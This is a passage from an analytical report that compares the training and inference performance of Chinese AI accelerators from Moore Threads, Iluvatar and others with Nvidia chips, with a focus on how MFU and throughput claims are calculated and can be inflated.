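Chip B did more computation than its MFU counts. It did not have enough memory to keep all its intermediate results, so it recalculated some or all of them during the backward pass. If it recalculated everything, it did eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or about 115 TFLOPS. If its peak were only half of the A100's, the bottom of the possible range, that would be 74% of peak. This is high for a large training run, so its true peak is probably well above half of the A100's.

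The speed test did not include an Nvidia chip. An A100 at an MFU of 25 to 35% would process 130 to 182 tokens per second on this model, so Chip D probably ran at 55 to 77% of an A100's speed, even though Chip D's peak performance is much higher.

### How 32 GB held back Chip D

Tang and colleagues attribute Chip D's result to its small memory and to communication between chips. To compensate, they had to use tensor parallelism across eight chips and CPU offloading, both of which added significant overhead.

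In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of every layer. Each chip stores and multiplies a slice of the layer's matrices, and the group then adds up the partial results, twice per layer in the forward pass alone. Chips A, B and C worked in groups of four, but Chip D needed groups of eight. Going from four chips to eight halves the arithmetic each chip does per layer but, with the usual method of adding up results in a ring, increases the data it exchanges by about a sixth. Each chip therefore exchanges more than twice as much data per unit of arithmetic. This slows fast chips most, because they finish their arithmetic sooner and then wait for data.

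Chip D's memory problem comes mainly from intermediate results. With eight pipeline stages and groups of eight, each chip holds one sixty-fourth of the model, or about 1.6 billion parameters. By the usual accounting, the parameters, gradients and optimizer states would take up about 11 GB, which fits easily in 32 GB. But the chip must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, and the first pipeline stage must store them for several texts at once.

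Adding pipeline stages doesn't solve this. With twice as many stages, the first chip holds half as many layers but has to keep twice as many texts in progress, so the total stays the same. Larger tensor groups do help, because they divide many of the results among more chips.

Even groups of eight did not have enough memory for Chip D, so the team also used CPU offloading, which moves data to the server's main memory and back when the chip needs it. Accessing main memory is far slower than accessing the chip's own memory. The paper does not specify which data the team moved or how much time the offloading took.

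Idle time in the pipeline was probably not the problem. The first chips in a pipeline wait at the end of each batch, and the last ones wait at the start. If each copy of the model handled one text at a time, waiting took up about 5% of the time on Chip D, which had eight stages, and 11% on Chip B, which had 16.

Chip D might do much better on a smaller model. A model with 7 billion parameters needs far less memory per layer and could run with little or no tensor parallelism. Chip D's MFU of 10 to 13% was measured on a larger model, so it would be a poor basis for predicting the chip's speed on other work.

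### Checking the answers, and mixing the chips

Before the speed tests, Tang and colleagues checked whether the four chips calculate accurately enough for training. They trained a model with 20 billion parameters for 300 steps on each chip and on an A100, using the same data, and compared the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, after every step. On average, the loss differed from the A100's by 0.4 to 0.6% on Chips A, B and C and by 1.2% on Chip D. All four were within the team's limit of 1.5%, but 300 steps are too few to rule out problems later in a long run.

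The team then trained the 100-billion-parameter model on all four kinds of chip together, 1,024 in total. The mixed cluster ran at 104% of the four groups' combined separate speeds with four times the original batch of text per step, and at 77% with the original batch size. The software assigns the early pipeline stages, which need the most memory, to chips with plenty of it. Chips with little memory take the later stages, where they need fewer of the memory-saving measures that slow training.

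This experiment gave Tang and colleagues a stake in the separate results, because they measure their software's success by dividing the mixed cluster's speed by the sum of the separate speeds. Slow separate runs therefore make the software look better. The researchers had no obvious reason to slow Chip D down deliberately, but they had less reason than its vendor to spend weeks tuning it. Because the chips are anonymous, vendors can't dispute the settings, outsiders can't repeat the test, and the results can't be used as evidence about any of the five startups' products.

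### Other comparisons, including a probable Biren chip

*HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on similar software, reports MFU for training Llama2-70B on several chips. An Nvidia chip reached 56.4% and an AMD chip 38.9%. Three more unnamed accelerators, labelled A, B and C, reached 45.3%, 28.8% and 35.3%, between half and four-fifths of the Nvidia chip's MFU.

Accelerator A is another slow chip with a high MFU. Its MFU was higher than the AMD chip's, but it reached 48 TFLOPS on this model, about half the AMD chip's 94. The figures need some caution because 94 TFLOPS at an MFU of 38.9% implies a peak of about 241 TFLOPS for the AMD chip, while the paper elsewhere gives AMD accelerators a peak of 383, so the speeds and percentages may come from different runs. The researchers, who work at the company Infinigence-AI, Tsinghua University, China Mobile and elsewhere, were also promoting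 their own software for mixed clusters.

A more recent paper, *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026), probably includes results from a Biren chip. It reports training Llama2-7B on chips from "Vendor X" (peak of about 300 TFLOPS, 32 GB) and "Vendor Y" (about 256 TFLOPS, 64 GB). The paper gives the same approximate specifications for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B, respectively, so these are probably the two chips. Its peak for the BR104P is well below the 512 TFLOPS in ZOMI's slides for the BR104, which suggests that the P version is slower.

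Vendor X's chip reached 70 TFLOPS, or 23% of its peak, and Vendor Y's reached 86 TFLOPS, or 34% of its peak. As in the test of Chip D, the chip with the higher peak and 32 GB of memory was slower. But Meng and colleagues write that X's effective training throughput is about 1.9 times Y's, which contradicts those speeds. Until someone resolves the conflict, the 70 TFLOPS figure is too uncertain to use as a measurement of Biren's hardware.

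The team's test of the two chips together has a similar problem. They put 8 of the model's 32 layers on X and the other 24 on Y, to suit the chips' memory, and measured 55 TFLOPS. They compare this with the chips' combined 156 TFLOPS and conclude that the arrangement wasted 65% of the available computing power. But they also report that Y was busy the whole time, in which case it should have contributed about 86 TFLOPS by itself. The 55 is more likely an average per chip, which would mean about 30% was wasted.

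The memory figures may be more useful to a buyer. Eight layers filled 88% of the 32 GB on X's chip, while 24 layers filled 78% of the 64 GB on Y's. Each layer took about 3.5 GB on X and 2.1 GB on Y, and Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the two vendors' software. On this evidence, X's chip has half as much memory as Y's but can hold only about a third as many layers.

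## Utilization reported from large training runs

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips, and only vendors and their biggest customers can test a chip at that scale. In December 2025, Moore Threads reported that KUAE, its cluster of 10,000 GPUs, reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 60% for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 40% for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. It also reported effective training time of over 90% and scaling efficiency, which is the speed per GPU on a large cluster relative to a smaller one, of 95%.

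### Moore Threads' 10,000-GPU cluster

Multiplying the MFU figures by an effective training time of 90% gives 54% of peak for dense models and 36% for MoE models over a whole run.

Li attributes both MFU figures to the full 10,000-GPU cluster, so they already include the scaling loss and don't need to be multiplied by the scaling efficiency.

The baseline for the 95% is unclear. On its S5000 product page, Moore Threads describes growth from thousands of GPUs to tens of thousands, so the baseline is probably a cluster that had already lost some speed per GPU. On its *MCCX D800 X1* page, the company claims a scaling efficiency above 91% for an earlier thousand-GPU cluster. If both losses applied to the same hardware, each GPU in the 10,000-GPU cluster would run at about 86% of its speed in a small system.

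Li's report does not name the models, but Moore Threads' product page identifies them as Llama3-70B, with an MFU above 60%, and "DeepSeek-236B", with an MFU above 40%. The second is evidently DeepSeek-V2, an MoE model that uses about 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. Moore Threads still does not state the precision, the peak throughput used to calculate MFU, or the length of each run.

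The choice of peak matters most when estimating capacity. If the S5000's 16-bit peak is about 500 TFLOPS, as the company's other claims suggest, the MFU figures correspond to 300 useful TFLOPS per card on the dense model and 200 on the MoE model. With interruptions included, the cluster would average about 2.7 exaFLOPS on the dense model and 1.8 on the MoE model, or 27% and 18% of the 10 exaFLOPS Moore Threads advertises.

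Effective training time above 90% is much easier to sustain for hours than for weeks, because a short run gives hardware little time to fail. Reflection managed 77% over the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining. Moore Threads published a comparison of training quality that covers the first 30,000 steps. At 200 useful TFLOPS per card, 10,000 cards training DeepSeek-V2 would process about 16 million tokens per second, so those steps would take only about 16 hours if each used 30 million tokens.

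The 60% figure is high but not impossible. Meta reached 38 to 43% on its H100s, and an Nvidia chip reached 56.4% on the similar Llama2-70B in the *HETHUB* tests described earlier. Xu's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* quotes a Moore Threads partner as saying that Chinese GPUs trail the leading foreign products by one to two generations. A high MFU is compatible with that view because slower chips are easier to keep busy.

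### The claim of over 90% MFU

According to the Chinese semiconductor news site ijiwei, Moore Threads made the much bolder claim in March 2025 that its newly released open-source training software could train Llama3 8B in FP8 at an MFU above 90%, with almost no effect on the model's error. If that meant 90% of the FP8 peak, the GPUs would have had almost no time to wait for memory, exchange data or do other work that MFU doesn't count.

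A caption in the same article helps identify the denominator. It puts the speedup from FP8 at 28%, presumably compared with BF16. The FP8 peak is normally twice the BF16 peak, so there are two cases to check:

| Peak used for the 90% figure | FP8 run, share of FP8 peak | BF16 run, share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 90% | 141% |
| BF16 | 45% | 70% |

If Moore Threads had divided by the FP8 peak, the FP8 run would have done useful work at 1.8 times the BF16 peak. The BF16 run, at 1/1.28 of that speed, would still have exceeded its own peak by 41%, which is impossible. Moore Threads must therefore have divided by the BF16 peak, and the FP8 run used about 45% of the chip's FP8 peak.

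The 45% figure slightly understates utilization, because mixed-precision training keeps some of the arithmetic in BF16. If four-fifths of the operations ran in FP8, the job's minimum possible time would be 60% of what it would be entirely in BF16, and utilization would be 54%.

The 28% speedup itself is credible. PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* reports gains of 22 to 28% from an FP8 format on a cluster of 1,856 Nvidia B200s. On eight AMD MI300X chips, PyTorch measured a gain of only 13.4% for Llama3 8B, with part of the backward pass still in BF16. The gains fall well short of a doubling because FP8 speeds up only the matrix multiplications and converting numbers between formats takes extra time.

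Dividing FP8 work by the BF16 peak is a legitimate convention if the label makes it clear. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this with 4-bit training and calls the result "BF16 MFU", explaining that it measures throughput rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits are used. Ding and colleagues also use the BF16 peak for every run in their benchmark. A figure calculated this way can exceed 100%, and multiplying it by the BF16 peak gives the useful speed.

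Multiplying a utilization figure by a peak other than the one used to calculate it gives the wrong throughput. If the 90% run used the S5000's chip, multiplying 90% by the advertised 1,000 TFLOPS would give 900 useful TFLOPS per card, but the correct result is about 450 if the 16-bit peak is 500.

Moore Threads may have used the same convention for the KUAE figures. The company says on the S5000's product page that FP8 improves training performance by over 30%. If the 60% figure is the throughput of an FP8 run divided by the BF16 peak, the same job in BF16 would have reached about 46%, much closer to Meta's results. The FP8 run would still have achieved a useful speed of 300 TFLOPS per card, but a customer training in BF16 would get only about 230.

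### Other choices that raise MFU

Even after this correction, the BF16 run's 70% is unusually high. Several choices in the calculation can raise an MFU figure without making training faster.

Counting recomputation has the largest effect on reported utilization. Full recomputation takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so counting all eight raises the figure by a third, for example from a true MFU of 45% to 60%.

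Counting recomputed work can even make a slower setup look faster. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an MoE model with 423 billion parameters on 512 GPUs from an unnamed vendor. An existing training system reached an MFU of 30.0% when it recomputed only some operations and 24.6% when it recomputed everything. Counting the repeated work would have raised the slower setup's figure to about 33%, above the faster setup's true MFU.

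The 30.0% MFU in the same experiment covers only normal steps. In about 2.9% of steps, too many tokens went to the same experts, the parts of an MoE model that each handle a share of the tokens. The GPUs holding those experts could then run out of memory and stop the job, and each restart took 284 seconds, about as long as 16 normal steps. If every such step had forced a restart, 100 steps would have taken as long as about 146 normal ones, average MFU would have fallen to about 20.5%, and the slower, safer setup would have finished first. The gap was smaller in Beam's pretraining, where MFU was 21% at the steady rate and 18% on average over all completed steps.

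Many MFU formulas also raise the operation count by including attention arithmetic that good training software mostly skips. A language model can relate each token only to earlier ones, so nearly half of all token pairs are irrelevant, and the software masks them out.

Moore Threads' own software evidently counts the masked half of attention when calculating MFU. The documentation for *SimuMax*, the company's simulator for predicting training speed, includes an example of Llama3 8B on Nvidia A100s in BF16. The predicted MFU is 49%, based on 843 trillion operations per GPU in each step. The model's parameters account for about 738 trillion of these, and the other 105 trillion match the arithmetic for attention between all pairs of tokens. Leaving out the masked half lowers the MFU to about 46%. The example uses texts of 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, counting the masked half would raise the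 MFU by more than a third.

Ding and colleagues also count attention in full, while *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's Ascend chips, counts only the unmasked part. Both conventions are defensible, but results under the two are not directly comparable.

The peak used to calculate MFU can vary too, even for one chip in one format. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, reports that a training run of Llama 3.1 405B on 1,152 Huawei 910B2 cards reached 44.2% of the chip's overall peak, or 47.1% of the peak of its matrix units alone.

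A data-sheet peak can also be wrong. *LLMQ* (2025) includes a test of one large matrix multiplication, the kind of work that should come closest to a chip's peak. Nvidia's L40S reached about 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOPS, while the consumer RTX 5060 Ti reached 108% of its supposed peak. MFU may therefore be low because the vendor overstated the peak, or high because the peak figure is too low. This is a particular problem for chips such as MetaX's C500, whose published peaks differ by almost a factor of two.

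For texts of 4,096 tokens, counting both full recomputation and masked attention would turn a true MFU of 42% into a reported one of about 60%. There is no evidence that Moore Threads counted recomputation in the KUAE figures, but the company has not published enough detail to rule this out.

Reporting tokens per GPU per second (TGS) would avoid the problem, because anyone could apply the same formula to every chip. Moore Threads promises "high MFU" on clusters of thousands of GPUs in the introduction to its training software, *MT-MegatronLM*, but gives no number. The software includes launch scripts for Llama3 and DeepSeek-V2, so a customer with enough S5000s could measure the speed independently.

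### The MT-infini-3B ranking

A speed ranking from an earlier Moore Threads training run means little without details of the test. In 2024 the company trained MT-infini-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on a cluster of about a thousand S4000 cards. The run took 13.2 days and reportedly had no faults or interruptions. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-made Moore Threads AI GPUs used for three billion parameter LLM training*, the cluster ranked third in a speed comparison, ahead of several Nvidia clusters.

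The comparison was with unidentified Nvidia chips, and the clusters were training different models. Tom's Hardware guessed that the chips were A100s and took the result as a sign that the S4000 was competitive with them. The specifications make it unlikely that the S4000 matched an A100. An A100 delivers 78 to 109 useful TFLOPS at the 25 to 35% MFU that the Lenovo researchers assume for its generation. The S4000's peak is 100 TFLOPS, so it would need an MFU of at least 78% to reach the bottom of that range. The Nvidia clusters may have had slower chips, heavier workloads or poorly tuned software, or the ranking may have used a measure other than raw speed.

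The result would have been far more useful with the number of training tokens, which would have let readers calculate the MFU. A thousand S4000s at peak could do about 1.14 × 10²³ operations in 13.2 days. A model with 3 billion parameters needs 18 billion operations per token, so the cluster could have processed at most about 6.3 trillion tokens. Each trillion tokens used in training would therefore correspond to an MFU of about 16%.

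If the claim of no interruptions is accurate, the S4000 cluster was stable for almost two weeks, but that doesn't show how fast it ran.

### Matching loss curves

In March 2026 BAAI, the Beijing research institute behind FlagOS, announced that it had verified training on chips from six Chinese companies. Iluvatar, MetaX and Moore Threads are among the five startups, and the other three companies were Cambricon, Hygon and Kunlunxin. The tests covered three types of model and five clusters of about a thousand cards each, some of which mixed different chips (纯钧, 2026, *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛*).

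The thousand-card MetaX cluster trained several large models, and BAAI said its performance and precision reached an advanced international level. The Moore Threads cluster trained a model for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Moore Threads said it had used the S5000 in the verification, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's Thread* (2026). For language models, BAAI said results on all six makes of chip closely matched those on mainstream foreign hardware. 纯钧 gives no tokens per second, MFU or training time for any of them.

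Training results from two chips are usually said to match when their loss curves match. If the curves diverge, one chip or its software may be rounding too coarsely or computing incorrectly. This comparison is especially useful for a new chip, because an error in a single mathematical routine can ruin weeks of training without stopping the job.

However, a loss curve normally plots loss against steps or tokens, not hours, so a chip that takes twice as long over every step can produce exactly the same curve. In Tang and colleagues' tests, for example, Chip D passed the loss check but used only 10 to 13% of its peak in training.

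Moore Threads' own loss comparison is also not evidence of speed. On the S5000's product page, the company reports that it trained DeepSeek-236B on a 10,000-GPU cluster and that, over the first 30,000 steps, the loss had a relative difference of 0.6% from the loss on a cluster of unnamed foreign flagship chips. This is stronger evidence of correct arithmetic than the 300 steps in Tang and colleagues' test. But loss falls slowly late in training, so even a lasting gap of 0.6% could take a noticeable amount of extra computation to close. The company also says that the model trained on its GPUs scored higher on later tasks than the one trained on the foreign chips. Small differences in such scores often arise by chance, and the scores don't measure speed either.

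BAAI's verification therefore helps a customer judge whether a model will train properly on these chips, but not how many of them would replace a given number of A100s. For that estimate, the best user report on a startup's GPU is still *SpikingBrain* (Pan et al.), which names MetaX's C550 and gives its speed, its MFU of 23.4%, and an Nvidia result for the same model.

### MoE training on other Chinese chips

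Two research teams have published MoE results on other Chinese hardware in more detail than Moore Threads gives for KUAE. Zhai and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 of the unnamed vendor's GPUs. Each GPU has 64 GB of memory and a BF16 peak of 480 TFLOPS. The team reports an MFU of 35% and total throughput of 2.012 exaFLOPS. Dividing that throughput by the GPUs' combined peak gives 34%, close to the reported MFU.

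Their average includes the time the machines took to restart after memory failures, but not the time staff took to respond. The most comparable KUAE figure is therefore the 36% utilization after accounting for interruptions. The two results are close, which makes Moore Threads' MoE claim more plausible but does not confirm it.

Zhai and colleagues had advantages that an ordinary customer might lack. They adjusted the model's dimensions to suit the hardware and used their own memory-management software, which was on average 13 to 14% faster than the two existing systems they tested. If that ratio held for the largest model, utilization with either of the other systems would have been about 31%.

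The other result comes from Huawei's Ascend 910C. *SLAI T-Rex* (Dongfang Li, Xiaodong Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The training updated every parameter, so each step had the same forward and backward passes as pretraining. The best configuration reached an MFU of 34.22%.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* gives a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per chip for Huawei's A3 system, derived from training logs. The table uses that peak for the 910C and the earlier estimate of 500 TFLOPS for the S5000. The Beam figures, from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, are for Nvidia hardware and are included for comparison.

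| Run | Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | MFU | Useful TFLOPS per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUAE, DeepSeek-236B | Moore Threads S5000 | about 500 | over 40% | about 200 |
| BaGuaLu-2, 1.04 trillion parameters | unnamed | 480 | 35% | about 165 |
| SLAI T-Rex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Huawei 910C, 64 GB | about 353 | 34.2% | about 120 |
| Beam pretraining, steady | Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 21% | about 470 |

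All three Chinese chips have a higher MFU than the B300, but each does less than half as much useful work. Moore Threads' lead over Huawei in MFU could be partly due to the different models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses an irregular form of attention that is hard to run efficiently on Ascend chips, whereas DeepSeek-V2 is older and simpler.

The Ascend figure is also uncertain. The *SLAI T-Rex* team used Huawei's MindSpeed software for at least part of its work. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a study of AI-written training software, could not establish whether the training throughput in MindSpeed's logs is based on an exact count of operations or a rougher approximation. The team also tested long-term stability on a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which it trained for 800 steps on 128 chips. That test is not evidence that the larger model could sustain 34% utilization for weeks.

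*SLAI T-Rex* reports an MFU of only 11.67% with the open-source training recipe. Dividing the work among chips better and using faster routines for the model's unusual operations made training 2.93 times as fast on the same type of hardware. The starting figure may matter more to a buyer than the final one. Moore Threads' 40% presumably came from similar tuning by the vendor's own engineers, so a customer's first run on the S5000 could be far slower.

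## Inference comparisons with Nvidia's H200 and other chips

On 28 October 2026 Iluvatar CoreX tested its newest data-centre GPU, the Tiangai 300, against Nvidia's H200 in front of journalists in Shanghai. Most of the comparison covered inference, which is easier for a new chip than large-scale training because a model can answer prompts on a few dozen cards or fewer. The H200 is also a competitor that Chinese customers can buy. Washington approved its sale to China in late 2025 and takes a 25% fee on each chip, according to 网易's *天垓300实测对标H200* (2026).

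### Iluvatar's Tiangai 300

Iluvatar launched the Tiangai 300 in July 2026 with 144 GB of memory, slightly more than the H200's 141 GB. Iluvatar's main claim is that the card has 1.05 times the H200's throughput, a figure it attributes to a third-party test. 快科技's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026) identifies the tester as Shanghai INESA, which completed the test in July. INESA has state backing, according to ServerNews' *Iluvatar CoreX заявила, что ИИ-ускоритель Tiangai 300 обошёл NVIDIA H200* (2026).

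INESA ran prefill and decode on separate machines and divided the whole system's throughput by the number of cards to get a per-card figure. The test covered four models and three kinds of use, according to 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*

Iluvatar's own laboratory produced the other inference results.

| Test | Tiangai 300 relative to H200 | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, prefill and decode separated, throughput per card | 1.05 times | INESA |
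| Attention, 64K tokens | 1.05 times | Iluvatar |
| GLM-5.3, MoE throughput, 64K tokens | 1.15 times | Iluvatar |
| Time to first token, agent tasks, 8K to 128K tokens | 10–30% lower | Iluvatar |
| Image and video generation, throughput | 1.02–1.05 times | Iluvatar |
| Recommendation models, throughput | 1.21 times | Iluvatar |

GLM-5.3 is a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is unclear whether the 1.15 figure applies to the whole model or only to its expert layers. If it applies only to the expert layers, the attention result suggests the whole model ran between 5% and 15% faster.

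Iluvatar had claimed a larger lead in January 2026. It said Tianshu, the chip design used in the Tiangai 300, was about 20% ahead of Nvidia's Hopper platform on work related to DeepSeek-V3, according to KrASIA's *Iluvatar CoreX lays out GPU roadmap to surpass Nvidia by 2027*. The lead that INESA measured is a quarter of that, but the two figures may have different baselines, because the Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and the much weaker H20.

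For training, Iluvatar compared its card with the H100 and claimed 1.33 times the throughput per card when eight cards fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in FP8. TecStudio's *Iluvatar CoreX diz que GPU Tiangai 300 supera NVIDIA H200* (2026) objects that the H200 is the card's declared competitor. The two Nvidia chips have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H100 has only 80 GB of memory, which could explain the entire lead. Fine-tuning every parameter typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB for this model, and eight H100s have 640 GB. If the H100s had to save memory by recomputing all activations, they did a third more arithmetic. A card that avoided this would be 1.33 times as fast even with the same arithmetic speed, and an H200 would probably have enough memory to avoid it too.

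It is unclear how many cards Iluvatar's IXL144 cabinet holds. The cabinet has 144 GPUs and about 10.1 terabytes of memory, or roughly 70 GB per GPU, half of what a Tiangai 300 card has. Either the cabinet uses a version of the card with less memory, or each card carries two GPUs and the cabinet holds 72 cards. In the second case, INESA's per-card result would make a cabinet equivalent to about 76 H200s instead of 151.

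### Undisclosed test conditions

The reports by 雷峰网, 网易 and 快科技 do not name the four models or give the precision, batch size, software versions or number of cards in INESA's test. They also do not state whether 1.05 is an average or who paid for the test. TecStudio calls the test independent, but an analyst cannot treat it as strictly independent without knowing who paid.

Precision could change the result most. Suppose the Tiangai 300 ran in FP8 and the H200 in BF16. The H200 would have had half its peak FP8 compute for processing prompts, and it would have fetched twice as many bytes of model weights for each step of generating output. Switching it to FP8 could nearly double its speed and cut the Tiangai 300's ratio from 1.05 to about 0.53. There is no evidence that INESA handicapped the H200 in this way, but the published information does not rule it out. The Tiangai 300 also supports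 FP4, which the H200 lacks. A lead from FP4 would be a real hardware advantage if the model's answers stayed accurate.

Old software on the H200 would also make its rival look faster by comparison. In the MLPerf rounds described earlier, Nvidia's software alone raised performance by up to 1.6 times in five months. The H200 is a mature chip and would probably gain less, but an improvement of just over 5% would put it ahead. Iluvatar says AI-assisted tuning nearly doubled the speed of one large-model task on its own cards, with the same hardware and precision, 网易 reported.

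Throughput also depends on how the cards are divided between prefill (processing prompts) and decode (generating answers). If one card can process the prompts of three requests per second or generate the answers to one, the best split of 16 cards is four for prefill and 12 for decode, which serves 12 requests per second. An even split would serve only eight, because the decode cards would be the bottleneck. A test that uses one chip's best split for its rival as well could therefore understate the rival's throughput by a third.

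The result also depends on which four models INESA chose. Iluvatar, for example, claims that its TY1200, a small chip for robots and local computers, has 1.2 times the performance of Nvidia's Thor T5000 on two Qwen models and 1.8 times on Cosmos-R2-8B. The choice of model alone can therefore raise the ratio by 50%.

A 5% lead is small compared with any of these effects. INESA's test is reasonable evidence that a well-tuned Tiangai 300 can roughly match the H200 on some models, but weak evidence that it is faster. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) limits the lead to "selected" workloads.

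### Throughput, latency and load

Throughput is the total work a system finishes per second for all its users, while latency is how long one user waits. A chip can have higher throughput than another but make each user wait longer. For example, if chip A processes eight requests at a time in 10 seconds, it finishes 0.8 requests per second. If chip B processes four at a time in 6 seconds, it finishes about 0.67 per second, but each user gets an answer 4 seconds sooner.

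ServerNews reported that in a text-to-image test at Iluvatar's demonstration, the Tiangai 300 generated 0.101 images per second, compared with 0.086 for the H200, but took 0.64 seconds longer per task.

Much of the Tiangai 300's 17% lead in throughput may come from the H200's failed tasks. The Tiangai 300 completed every task, while the H200 completed 87.5%. If the rates count only finished images, an H200 that completed every task in the same time would have made about 0.098 images per second, reducing the lead to 3%. That would agree with the 2 to 5% that Iluvatar's laboratory found. The failures would count against the H200 if it missed a time limit, but not if they came from a faulty installation.

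The number of simultaneous requests, or load, can change a comparison even more. DeepSeek has published speed curves for its model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B200, with the same settings on both. These results show the effect clearly, although Huawei is not one of the five startups. The speeds below come from 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, which read them off DeepSeek's charts. Dividing each speed by the number of requests gives the speed one user sees.

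| Requests per card | Ascend (tokens/s per card) | B200 (tokens/s per card) | Ascend ÷ B200 | Ascend, per user | B200, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

With eight requests, both cards have capacity to spare, and the Ascend reaches 93% of the B200's performance. As the load grows, this falls to 36% because the Ascend reaches its limits first, with half the B200's memory bandwidth and less than a fifth of its peak FP8 compute. A vendor could truthfully report either figure, depending on the load it chose.

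Comparing the cards at the same number of requests also favours the Ascend. With 64 requests per card, each Ascend user gets 131 tokens per second and each B200 user gets 280, which puts the Ascend's throughput at 47% of the B200's. But the B200 could serve more users at 131 tokens per second each, for a total of roughly 26,500 tokens per second. At that equal speed per user, the Ascend's throughput is about 32% of the B200's.

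Iluvatar says it kept the user's experience equal in its GLM-5.3 test, which is the more meaningful condition, but the reports do not include the speed or waiting time it used. They also omit the Tiangai 300's bandwidth. If that bandwidth is close to the H200's, the Tiangai 300's ratio may depend less on load than the Ascend's.

### The S5000 on DeepSeek R1

At its developer conference in December 2025, Moore Threads reported results from a test with SiliconFlow, an AI infrastructure provider. Each S5000 processed more than 4,000 tokens per second in prefill and more than 1,000 in decode on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, according to Xu. These figures are a vendor's statement about a test with its partner.

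DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, prefill at 4,000 tokens per second uses about 300 useful TFLOPS, or 30% of the S5000's advertised 1,000 TFLOPS if that is its FP8 peak. This estimate assumes that the card computed every token, so it is too high if the 4,000 included cached input. Decode at 1,000 tokens per second uses about 74 TFLOPS, or 7%, which is a normal drop because memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

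The decode figure is the total for all users, so it could mean 50 users at 20 tokens per second each or 10 users at 100. The service would be far more pleasant to use at the higher speed. Xu's report omits the number of users, the prompt length, the precision and any Nvidia result. The test therefore shows that the S5000 can serve a very large model at a useful rate, but not how many H200s it would replace.

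### The prefill white paper

Moore Threads gave much more detail in its August 2026 white paper, which proposes using the S5000 for prefill and an unnamed "GPU A*" for decode. In the test, Moore Threads used S5000s for both stages, with 16 cards on prefill and 32 on decode, to run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model in FP8. With 90% of the input already cached, an eight-card server handled 95,920 tokens per second, of which the cards computed about 9,600.

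The cache has the largest effect on the published figure. If only half of the input were cached and the cards still computed 9,600 tokens per second, the total would be about 19,200, a fifth of that figure. The real drop might be slightly smaller, because the cards must compare new tokens at the end of a long prompt with more earlier text, so these tokens can take more work than the average token in a prompt processed from the start.

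A high cache rate is plausible for an AI agent, which sends nearly the same long history to the model at every step, but much less so for a service that receives a different document each time. Moore Threads filled the cache to 90% before each test, so its result doesn't show how often a real service would reach that level.

The model generated only one token per request, so the test barely measured decode. The per-card figure excludes the 32 decode cards, which is fair for measuring prefill because those cards did very little work. But a customer has to buy cards for both stages. Dividing the same throughput by all 48 cards gives about 4,000 tokens per second per card instead of 12,000, and longer answers might require a different mix of prefill and decode cards. To support its emphasis on prefill, Moore Threads cites research from the University of Michigan and Stanford in which coding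 agents read about 154 tokens for every token they wrote.

The result also depends on the time limit. Moore Threads chose the highest throughput at which the median request received its first token within 6 seconds. For prompts of 64K tokens, the median wait was 5.7 seconds. The two prefill servers together completed about three prompts per second, so around 17 were waiting or in progress at any moment. At that rate, the servers take a third of a second to compute the new tokens in one prompt, so most of the wait probably came from sharing the machines with other requests. A limit of 1 or 2 seconds would allow less sharing and would probably lower the throughput.

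Longer prompts also reduced the server's total throughput, to 75,028 tokens per second at 128K tokens and 44,206 at 400K, still with 90% cached.

In the proposed design, a customer would get the output speed of the A*, not the S5000. The A* is most likely an Nvidia chip, because a diagram in the white paper labels it with Nvidia's CUDA. Replacing the A* with a faster chip could improve the service without any change to the S5000s.

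Iluvatar has shown a similar mixed system, in which the Tiangai 300 handles prefill and the attention part of decode while another company's accelerator handles the experts. Iluvatar reports 60% lower decode latency, according to 雷峰网. That figure is for the two chips together, so it doesn't add to the Tiangai 300's lead over the H200.

The white paper's income estimate helps settle the S5000's peak. Moore Threads calculates that a fully loaded server could earn about 646,000 yuan a month at Z.ai's prices, or 161,500 yuan per petaFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS). These figures imply 4 petaFLOPS per server, or 500 TFLOPS per card, which matches the earlier estimate of the card's 16-bit peak and is half the advertised 1,000. About 69% of the estimated income comes from cached tokens, which the cards did not have to compute, so the estimate measures speed even less directly than the token count does.

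### Announcements that a model runs

Chinese chip companies and their partners often announce that a card supports a new model on or near the day the model is released. This support is useful to customers who want to use the model immediately, but the announcement, like a CAICT compatibility certificate, is not evidence of the card's speed.

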